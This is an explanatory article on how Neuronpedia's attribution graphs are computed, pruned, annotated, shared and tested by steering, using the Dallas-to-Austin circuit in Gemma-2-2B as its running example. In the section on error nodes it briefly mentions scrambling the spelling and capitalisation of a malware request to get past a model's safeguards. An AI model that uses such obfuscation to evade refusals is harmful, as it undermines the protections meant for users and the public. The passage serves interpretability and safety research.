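# Neuronpedia's shared attribution graphs: how they are made, annotated and used

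## What the shared graphs are and where they came from

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for interpretability research, the study of how AI models work internally. One of its tools, the Circuit Tracer, draws attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps a language model took to predict the next word. Anyone with a browser can generate a graph, annotate it and share it by sending its web address. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, launched the tool on 29 May 2025.

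Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* opens with a graph for the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The sentence runs along the bottom, split into pieces, with columns of small circles above the pieces and lines connecting the circles. The model's candidates for the next word are at the top, with "Austin" ranked first. The page also has a selector for the model (here Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind) and a menu of other graphs. This graph is called "gemma-fact-dallas-austin".

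The example is useful because the prompt never mentions Texas. A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Nobody programmed either route, so finding out which one the model uses requires examining its internal computation.

### What the circles stand for

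A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. The Dallas prompt is ten tokens long, plus a marker that the software adds at the start. Gemma-2-2B processes them in 26 successive layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to its numbers.

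A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, which is how anything about "Dallas" can reach the final "is", where the model has to produce its answer. In *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features*, Olah distinguishes where each attention head (a single unit of attention) attends from what information it reads and writes. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information there with thousands of simple units called neurons.

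Labeling each circle in the graph with what a neuron does works badly, for two reasons that *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives. Neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires for many unrelated concepts. They are also rarely at exactly zero, so it is hard to say when a neuron is "on". The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it must "smear" each concept across many of them, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) puts it.

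The case against neurons has since weakened a little. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, one of the standard replacements for neurons. They also built a circuit-tracing method directly on neurons. The graphs on Neuronpedia use features instead.

A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that ideally stands for one concept. To find features, researchers train a separate network to rewrite the list of numbers representing this activity as a much longer list, often at least 32 times as long, in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry corresponds to one feature. The training rewards the network for preserving the information and keeping few features active at once. It doesn't guarantee that a feature will mean something to people, though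 many do.

People work out a feature's meaning afterwards, from the passages where it is most active and the next tokens it makes more likely. Neuronpedia uses language models to write its labels, which can be unreliable. For example, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that the site's older labelling method described feature 5943 in layer 21, which appears above the word "is" in the Dallas graph, as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also uses the tokens the feature promotes, labelled it "cities".

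The auxiliary network can be designed in several ways, and the choice matters for tracing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activity at one place in the model and rebuilds it. This shows which concepts are present there, but not how the MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and produces the MLP's output. It therefore stands in for the MLP's computation, so a researcher can follow an effect from one feature to the next without going through the neurons.

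Each feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also contribute to the MLP outputs of every later layer. If a model carries the same piece of information through ten layers, a CLT can show it as one feature where PLTs may need a chain of nearly identical features. Hanna and colleagues note that CLTs give sparser circuits, but CLTs are harder to train. Anthropic's original research used CLTs. The Dallas graph that visitors see first uses PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, with about 16,000 features per layer.

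Swapping all of a model's MLPs for transcoders, while leaving attention in place, gives a replacement model. It is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, and the replacement picked the same next token half the time. An attribution graph makes up the difference by writing the transcoders' mistakes into the picture, which is why it needs four kinds of node:

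- input nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at a given position;
- error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce;
- output nodes, or logits, for the likeliest next tokens.

Each line between nodes represents the direct effect of one node on another. The software hides the nodes and lines with the least influence on the output to keep the graph readable. Error nodes have no lines leading into them, so a path traced back to one ends there, and the graph doesn't show where the error came from.

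The method holds the attention pattern fixed at whatever the model computed for the prompt, and the graph has no nodes for attention. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a graph therefore shows the information that moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model moved it.

### From Anthropic's papers to a public website

Anthropic published the method on 27 March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* described it and tried it on the 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in ten investigations of behaviours such as multi-step reasoning and planning.

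Readers could explore the resulting graphs but had difficulty making their own. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. Ameisen and colleagues had released their viewer's code and guidance on training CLTs, but according to Hanna and colleagues, no public implementation of the graph-finding algorithm existed when they began building one. Finding, testing and drawing a circuit also required separate tools, not all of which worked together.

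Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the missing implementation, an open-source library called circuit-tracer, as participants in the Anthropic Fellows program. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two lead authors of the March papers, mentored them. The library computes graphs, displays them for annotation, and lets users change a feature's activation to check whether the model's output changes as expected from the graph. It relies on others to train the transcoders, the step that requires the most compute.

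People who don't write code or own a suitable graphics card still can't use a library (Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B). Neuronpedia gave them a website to use instead. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, which already hosted a large public catalogue of features. He made its code public on 31 March 2025, four days after Anthropic's papers came out. His announcement, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), used the slogan "Interpretability tools for absolutely everyone, for free". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the website integration to Decode Research, with Lin as Neuronpedia lead and Curt Tigges as science lead.

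Anthropic also backs the site, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and others listed on Neuronpedia's home page. The library moved to Decode Research in February 2026, according to Decode Research's *Releases*, so the same organisation now looks after the code and the website.

### What the collection contains

Visitors can browse only a menu of featured graphs. Lin explained in June 2025 that the site features two groups by default: the Gemma-2-2B graphs from the circuit-tracer repository, some with circuits that people have already marked up, and the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from Anthropic's paper. Visitors can explore the Haiku graphs but cannot run a new prompt through the model.

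An author who wants a graph in the menu asks the site's staff by email or on Slack. Lin set no conditions when inviting these requests, and being in the menu does not mean that a graph is good. At launch, Anthropic included some graphs that its researchers had not analysed, hoping that other people would find something in them.

Most graphs are not in the menu. A user types a prompt, clicks "Generate Graph" and gets a graph within seconds. The menu has two filters, "Featured" and "Mine", so other users can apparently open a graph that isn't featured only if they have the link. People therefore share graphs mostly by posting links elsewhere.

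Researchers can also upload graphs computed on their own machines, with any model, transcoder or software, provided that the file fits Neuronpedia's format. Lin's two examples are a graph of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, from researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, and a graph of Gelu-4L, a tiny four-layer research model, from the open research group EleutherAI. According to Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the company used GPT-2 Small because earlier researchers had already worked out how it handles a "greater than" task, so Goodfire could check whether CLTs recovered a known answer.

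Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, fifteen days after the launch. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put the total at over 7,000 in a joint report by five organisations. These round figures imply roughly 330 graphs a day in the first two weeks and perhaps 40 a day over the next eight weeks, which suggests that many people tried the tool out of curiosity and a smaller group kept using it.

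The August figure seems to be the latest public one. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million community explanations, but no total for graphs.

These numbers count generated graphs, and generating one takes a single click, so they don't show how many findings the graphs produced. A graph that somebody made to try out the button counts the same as one that a researcher spent a week labelling and testing. It is unknown how many of the 7,000 anyone annotated, let alone checked with an experiment.

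### Which models the site supports

Gemma-2-2B was the only model on which visitors could generate graphs at launch. Neuronpedia has since added others:

| Model | Maker | Added | What stands in for the MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Google DeepMind | May 2025 | PLTs from Gemma Scope, about 16,000 features per layer |
| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | August 2025 | PLTs by Hanna and Piotrowski, about 164,000 features per layer |
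| Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | April 2026 | Transcoders from the OpenMOSS team, with additional features for attention |

Qwen3-4B was the first "thinking" model on the list, one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) hoped that people would compare this visible reasoning with the internal steps in the graph. The first version was not well suited to that, because it limited prompts to 64 tokens, very few for a thinking model, and users could not yet steer the model, that is, change a feature's activation and watch the output. The Qwen3-4B example on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page is accordingly simple. A user asks the model its name, the model writes only that the answer is obvious before it replies, and the graph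 explains the token that comes after "My name is Q".

*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced a new version of the library that added support for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 models go up to 27 billion parameters, compared with roughly 2 billion for the original Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT* page, for the largest chat version, has a button for generating new graphs.

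The graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, add features for attention. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, trained sparse features for the model's attention as well as its MLPs. The site draws attention features as triangles among the circles, a fifth kind of node (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Clicking on a triangle shows the features that made the model attend from one position to another, which the original graphs leave out. The announcement included a new version of the Dallas graph with these triangles.

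No further model seems to have followed. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists five more posts between May and October 2026, all with titles about other tools. The Circuit Tracer was still available in late November 2026 and was last updated in April 2026. In August, Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, presented a faster engine that now runs all of the site's production work, including circuit tracing. It supports larger models and longer prompts, so the 64-token limit of 2025 is not a reliable guide to what the site accepts today.

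The library supports more models than the website does. Its PyPI page lists transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Someone with the hardware can trace any of these models locally and upload the graph to Neuronpedia.

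## How a graph is computed and pruned

To build a graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, the circuit-tracer library first runs Gemma-2-2B on the prompt once, as it would to get an ordinary answer. During this run, it records which transcoder features are active at each position and how strongly. It also stores the attention patterns and the output of every MLP.

Next, the library picks which outputs to explain, since most possible next tokens have only a tiny probability. According to Hanna and colleagues, it takes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already covers 95% of the probability. A user can change this number, or trace the difference between two tokens' scores to see, for example, why the model scored "Austin" higher than "Houston".

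The library then subtracts each transcoder's output from the real MLP's output and stores the remainders in the error nodes. The Dallas prompt has 286 error nodes, one for each of the 26 layers at each of the eleven positions. Ameisen and colleagues call the model with these remainders added back the local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that it behaves exactly like the original, but only on the prompt used to compute the remainders, because another prompt would leave different ones. The match is not evidence that the transcoders work well, since the error nodes make up any difference by construction.

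### Why the edges are exact

For an edge from a source feature s to a target node t, the weight is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two. To get w, the library takes the direction that the source feature writes into the residual stream, follows it along every route to the target that doesn't pass through another MLP, and measures how well the result lines up with the direction that the target feature reads. Some routes stay at one position. Others pass through attention heads to a later position.

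Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature promoting "Austin" has a strength of 0.5. The edge between them then has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other edges into the "Austin" feature add up to 1, its total input is 3 plus a constant specific to that feature. The feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

Effects can be attributed this way only if they add up, and in an ordinary language model they don't. Attention divides a fixed amount of weight among the earlier tokens, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a feature that makes the stream larger also shrinks the contributions of other features. The effects of the MLP neurons don't add up either, but the transcoders have already replaced those neurons.

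Circuit-tracer therefore freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values it recorded during the run. With those fixed, only addition and multiplication by constants occur between one feature's output and the next feature's input. The combined effect of two sources therefore equals the sum of their separate effects, and the edge weights are exact.

The edges are exact only for the frozen model. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. An edge correctly accounts for what happened on this prompt, but it is only a prediction about what would happen if somebody changed the feature. Researchers therefore test their graphs by steering.

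The library computes the edges with backward passes, which are also used in training. A backward pass starts at a chosen quantity in the model and works back through the layers, calculating how much each earlier quantity affects it. One pass from a target node gives the edges from all earlier nodes, so the library needs one pass per target. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with two older approaches. Some researchers switched off features one at a time and reran the model, which took a lot of compute even for small models. Others used gradients to estimate the effects, which was faster but less accurate.

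The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so the library sets a limit. Its PyPI page gives a default of 7,500 feature nodes and batches of 256 backward passes, or about 30 batches for a graph at the limit. The library is meant to keep the most influential features, but it has to compute edges to identify them. Ameisen and colleagues describe an iterative method in which the software starts from the outputs, traces back from the features that look most influential so far, updates the ranking and repeats until it reaches the limit.

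### Ranking the nodes

The unpruned graph is far too large to read. Anthropic's CLTs have on the order of a hundred active features at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

A node can strongly affect the output without a strong direct edge to it, because its effect may pass through other nodes. The pruning algorithm therefore measures influence over all paths. It first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, then rescales each node's incoming edges so they sum to 1. An edge of 0.6 now means the source supplied 60% of the target's input.

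These numbers form a table, which Ameisen and colleagues also call A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths between nodes, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The sum of all these tables has a short formula:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several outputs, the algorithm averages their rows, weighting each by its output's probability.

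In a toy graph with invented numbers, the output L receives 0.6 of its input from feature F2, 0.3 from feature F1 and 0.1 from an error node. F2 receives 0.8 of its input from F1 and 0.2 from the input token E. F1 receives all of its input from E. E could be the token "Dallas", F1 a feature for Texas, F2 a feature that promotes "Austin", and L the answer "Austin".

| Node | Calculation | Influence on L | Cumulative share |
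|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.0 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.378 |
| F1 | 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.706 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.958 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.000 |

F1's direct edge is 0.3, half of F2's, but F1 ranks higher because most of F2's input comes from F1. The influences add up to 2.38 because a path from E through F1 and F2 counts towards all three nodes. The last column gives the running total as a share of 2.38.

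Because the calculation takes absolute values, a node that pushed hard against "Austin" gets the same influence as one that pushed equally hard for it. A high rank therefore shows that a node mattered, but not in which direction. Even so, when Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on a sample of 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in the model's output better than the feature's direct edge or its activation did.

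### Cutting the graph down

The algorithm keeps nodes from the top of the ranking for as long as their cumulative share stays within a threshold. In the toy graph, a threshold of 0.96 keeps E, F1 and F2 and drops only the error node. A threshold of 0.8 also drops F2, because including it would take the total to 0.958. (Both results assume that the output itself always stays. Read literally, the published pseudocode gives outputs an influence of zero at this step.)

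F2 supplied 60% of the output's input, so the lower threshold has removed a real step. The pruned graph shows Texas leading directly to "Austin", without the feature in between. This toy example exaggerates the danger, because F2 holds a quarter of all the influence, and a single node rarely holds that much in a graph with thousands of nodes. But a step missing from a pruned graph may still have been removed by the threshold, and a user who suspects this can loosen the threshold to check.

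Next, to prune edges, the algorithm recalculates influence for the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by its target's influence, or by the target's probability if the target is an output. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a second threshold. In the toy graph without its error node, the weakest edge is the shortcut from E to F2, with about 5% of the total score. A threshold of 0.98 or 0.95 keeps this edge, but 0.9 would remove it.

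Ameisen and colleagues use thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, which they say they chose by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. The library's PyPI page lists the same values as defaults. The example in Hanna and colleagues' paper uses 0.8 and 0.95, so it discards 5% of the edge score instead of the default 2%. Two people who trace the same prompt can therefore get different graphs, and anyone comparing shared graphs should check the thresholds first.

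With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people then group nodes by hand.

### Scoring what the graph explains

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains in terms of features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node. In the toy graph, every path back from L ends at E or at the error node. E has an influence of 0.90 and the error node has 0.10, so the replacement score is 0.90.

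The completeness score penalizes errors less heavily. It is the average share of a node's direct inputs that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. In the toy graph, error nodes supply none of the input to F1 and F2 and a tenth of the input to L, so the completeness score is about 0.96.

The two scores diverge when errors occur early. Suppose half of F1's input came from a second error node instead of from E. The replacement score would fall to 0.51, because most paths run through F1 and half of them now end in an error. Completeness would fall only to 0.79, because the inputs of F2 and L haven't changed. Real graphs have a similar gap. One of Anthropic's CLT graphs had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone".

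Researchers can also use the scores to decide how much to prune, by counting removed nodes as error. Lindsey and colleagues add each removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and position. In the toy graph, removing F2 this way lowers the replacement score from 0.90 to 0.30.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the trade-off on one prompt, in which the model has to complete an acronym:

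| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes for a loss of 0.04, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes for a loss of 0.12. The default seems a reasonable compromise for a human reader, but it leaves almost a third of the important inputs unexplained. All four graphs are Anthropic's own. A graph of Gemma-2-2B on Neuronpedia comes from a different model with different transcoders, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers.

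### Where errors block the trace

A graph can get a middling score even when its errors fall on the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalisation of the request, and the model refuses. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes above the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request.

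This is probably because scrambled text is rare in the transcoders' training data. This matters for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text on purpose. The problem also extends beyond strange text. After several groups had tried the method on open models, Lindsey and colleagues reported that in many cases error nodes were too common for them to trace the important circuits.

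Inactive features are missing as well, because the library builds nodes only from active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which represent being unable to answer a question and are suppressed by features for well-known people. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the default graph has no nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

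### What frozen attention hides

Both scores measure only what the transcoders failed to reproduce. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, and neither score reflects this large gap. A graph could have a replacement score near 1 and still leave out the step that produced the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Researchers have known for years that small models do this with an attention head called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word, "Aunt", attends to the word after it, and copies that word. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally" but nothing about "Aunt", so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. Older methods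 could explain this case, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own is a kind of regression here.

A multiple-choice question is harder because the mechanism isn't known in advance. The user asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph attributes this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, which is what a reader would most want to know. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct answer to such questions, and steering experiments confirmed that they play a crucial role. They suspect that these features direct attention towards the right option, but acknowledge that much of this is conjecture.

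Some gaps are harder to notice. In a graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues guess that the word works mainly by directing attention. A reader who relied on the graph alone would conclude that the word was nearly irrelevant.

Attention could be traced instead of frozen, but this would mean considering many pairs of features. A head's attention scores come from comparing a query, computed at the position that is attending, with a key, computed at each position it could attend to. Each score depends on the query and key together, so explaining it requires pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. If each side has 100 active features, a single head has 10,000 pairs to consider for just two positions. Several heads may also perform the same function together,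 in which case studying any of them alone can mislead.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the second problem in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (LORSA), does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. It replaces a layer's attention heads with many more, simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. They report that LORSA finds cleaner and finer-grained versions of behaviours that researchers had already seen in ordinary heads, such as induction.

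The OpenMOSS team, which developed LORSA, then combined it with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. It announced them on 12 February 2026 with the paper *Bridging the Attention Gap*, according to the news page of *Llamascopium*, the team's training software. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had noted that nobody had yet reproduced attention-aware attribution graphs on open models. Neuronpedia has such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

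Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes two lists that query-key tracing produces for each attention feature in these graphs. One lists the single features that contributed most to the attention score, and the other lists pairs of a query feature and a key feature that contributed together. For the Aunt Sally text, a good result would pair a query feature for "the current word is Aunt" with a key feature for "the previous word was Aunt", which is the step missing from the original graph.

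This answers the objection in principle. How well it works in practice is harder to judge, because Lin and colleagues gave no replacement or completeness scores when they announced the feature. LORSA also copies the attention it replaces imperfectly, so it presumably adds its own errors, and a path that used to pass through frozen attention without loss may now end in an error node.

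## How people annotate, test and share a graph

Turning a pruned graph into an explanation is slow. A user has to find the influential features, work out what they respond to, and assemble them into a circuit small enough to read. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) repeats an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that this takes an experienced circuit tracer about two hours per prompt.

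### Reading and pinning nodes

The interface has four panes. The largest shows the whole graph, and a user starts by clicking a node there, often the output. A second pane then lists the nodes that contribute most to the selected node and the nodes it contributes most to. In the Dallas graph, selecting "Austin" brings up the features that contributed most to that answer. Selecting one of those brings up its inputs, and the user can repeat this until they reach the words of the prompt.

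A third pane shows the passages where a feature is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely, as evidence of what the feature means. For the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, Neuronpedia takes these passages from 24,576 text samples of 128 tokens each, about three million tokens in all, so a feature for something rare may have few good examples.

The most useful evidence for labelling a feature depends on its layer. Ameisen and colleagues find that many features in early layers respond to a particular word, which is obvious from the passages that activate them. Many features in late layers promote a particular word, so the list of promoted tokens is more useful. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them may also require looking at their neighbours in the graph.

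Even experts mislabel features. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that detects a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. From the passages alone, they thought it detected sums ending in 5. Because the feature involved arithmetic, they could plot its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature related to refusing requests, so a mistake in its label would be much harder to catch.

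The library's PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the annotation controls. To replace a label, a user clicks "Edit". Ctrl+click (Cmd+click on a Mac) pins a node to the fourth pane, which shows the user's proposed circuit, called the subgraph. Holding G while clicking pinned nodes combines them into a supernode, and clicking the supernode's label renames it.

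### Automatic labels

The Gemma-2-2B transcoders have more than 400,000 features, too many for people to label by hand, so most users first see a label that a language model wrote. Neuronpedia's older labelling method gave the language model text passages with a feature's activation on each token. This method usually failed on features that predict a word, because the useful evidence is the token after the one where the feature is active.

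The method that Lin introduced in June 2025 gives the language model two more lists: the tokens that the feature promotes, and the tokens that come immediately after its strongest activations. If the second list has a pattern, the model writes "say" followed by the pattern. For feature 14110 in layer 20, the older method produced "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the label. The next token was "8" in every passage, so the new method produced "say 8". The promoted tokens would not have helped, since they had nothing to do with the number 8.

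Lin ran the new method on layers 16 to 25, the later part of the model, where features that predict a word are common. He acknowledges that the method may miss subtler patterns that extend over longer texts, because it uses very short labels and often works from lists of tokens instead of full passages. He hadn't found an example when he announced the method, but he didn't describe a systematic search for one.

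Short labels can also leave out what matters on a particular prompt. For example, in the annotated Dallas graph, the "cities" feature in layer 21 is in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

### Grouping features by role

People group features because several often play the same role on a prompt. In the acronym graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same three features might belong in different groups.

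Transcoders also tend to split a concept into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A person who builds a "say during" supernode is therefore reconstructing a concept that the transcoder has no single feature for.

As a rule of thumb, the nodes in a supernode should promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. Annotators still rely heavily on judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, for example, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried several ways of clustering nodes automatically, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. More recently, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports that language models can produce groups as interpretable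 as human ones.

The subgraph pane also draws edges between supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group S to a target group T as a weighted average over the nodes t in T:

weight(S→T) = Σ eₜ · aₜ / Σ eₜ

Here aₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from S, and eₜ is the share that comes from anywhere outside T. Nodes that receive most of their input from other members of their own group get less weight.

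For example, suppose a "Texas" supernode has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 40% from "Dallas". The second gets half its input from the first and 10% from "Dallas". The edge from "Dallas" to the supernode has a weight of (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.25 for a plain average.

### What a link contains

The web address of an annotated graph stores the pinned nodes, the supernodes with their names, and the pruning level. Anyone who opens the link sees the same circuit. Hanna and colleagues link to the Dallas graph in their circuit-tracer paper, and their link has 26 pinned nodes. It sorts 19 of them into five supernodes:

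| Supernode | Nodes | Word they sit above | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | capital | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | 2 | state | 0, 6 |
| Texas | 6 | Dallas | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | is | 18, 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | is | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

Each feature node's name gives its layer, feature number and position. The node 16_25_9, from the "Texas" supernode, is feature 25 in layer 16 at position 9. The marker at the beginning of the prompt is position 0, which makes "Dallas" position 9. A node is one feature at one position, so feature 15589 in layer 20 appears twice, once in the "Texas" supernode above "Dallas" and once on its own above "is".

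The other ungrouped nodes are two more features, the input tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and an output. The link also sets the node threshold to 0.6, stricter than the default of 0.8, so the graph opens with fewer nodes.

The link conflicts with the paper's text about which transcoder produced the graph. Hanna and colleagues write that they used their CLTs with 2.5 million features. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* lists about 98,000 features per layer for these CLTs. But the highest feature number in the link is 15,589, which fits the Gemma Scope PLTs that Neuronpedia lists for this graph. The chance that 21 features picked at random from the CLTs would all have numbers this low is far less than one in a trillion. The linked graph therefore almost certainly uses the PLTs, even if the experiment in the paper used CLTs.

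Because the annotation is in the address, an author can publish a circuit as a link in a paper, and a program can read the node names from the link and steer those features. A reader who doubts the "Texas" supernode can open it and check the passages for each of its six features. However, the Dallas link doesn't include the reasons for the grouping or the results of any tests. It also works only as long as Neuronpedia hosts the graph, because the address contains only the graph's name and the annotation, not the thousands of edges.

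Users can also save subgraphs on the site and reopen them with the "Save" and "Load" buttons. Researchers who need many graphs can use the API, which lets programs call the site directly. Lin says generating a graph takes one line of Python, and researchers can get a higher usage limit for free if they ask.

### Uploading a graph

An uploaded graph must be a JSON file, a common text format for structured data, that follows Neuronpedia's published schema. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires four parts:

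- metadata, including the graph's name, the model and the prompt;
- the saved annotation, which can be empty;
- the nodes, each with a layer, position, type and label;
- the links, each with a source, target and weight.

Authors paste the graph file into a validator, which reports errors and missing fields. To show what the features mean, they can host the feature data themselves or use pages already on Neuronpedia. To use Neuronpedia's pages, they have to combine each feature's layer number l and feature number f into a single number, (l + f)(l + f + 1)/2 + f, which is different for every pair. For example, feature 5943 in layer 21 becomes 17,793,573.

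The validator checks a graph's format but not whether its edge weights are correct. Pruning thresholds and generation settings are optional fields, so an uploaded graph can pass without the information readers need to compare it with another.

### Steering the Dallas circuit

A user can test a circuit on Neuronpedia by pinning a node or supernode, clicking "Steer" and changing its strength. Lin tested the Dallas circuit this way in August 2025, starting from the hypothesis that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then to the idea of a capital, then to Austin.

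When Lin suppressed the "capital" supernode, the model answered "Texas", naming the state rather than its capital. When he suppressed "Texas" instead, it answered "Albany", which is still a capital, but of New York. Both results fit the hypothesis, though it doesn't predict New York in particular, and Lin doesn't explain that result.

Users can also steer with features that are not in the graph. Lin searched for a California feature, added it at a chosen position and increased its strength. The model then answered "Sacramento". Lin calls such results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, but not proof.

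Hanna and colleagues ran a similar test and published the probabilities. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original activation, presumably their activation on the Oakland prompt. They applied both changes in layers 16 to 21.

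| Rank | Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| 2 | not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| 3 | the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| 4 | Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| 5 | Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

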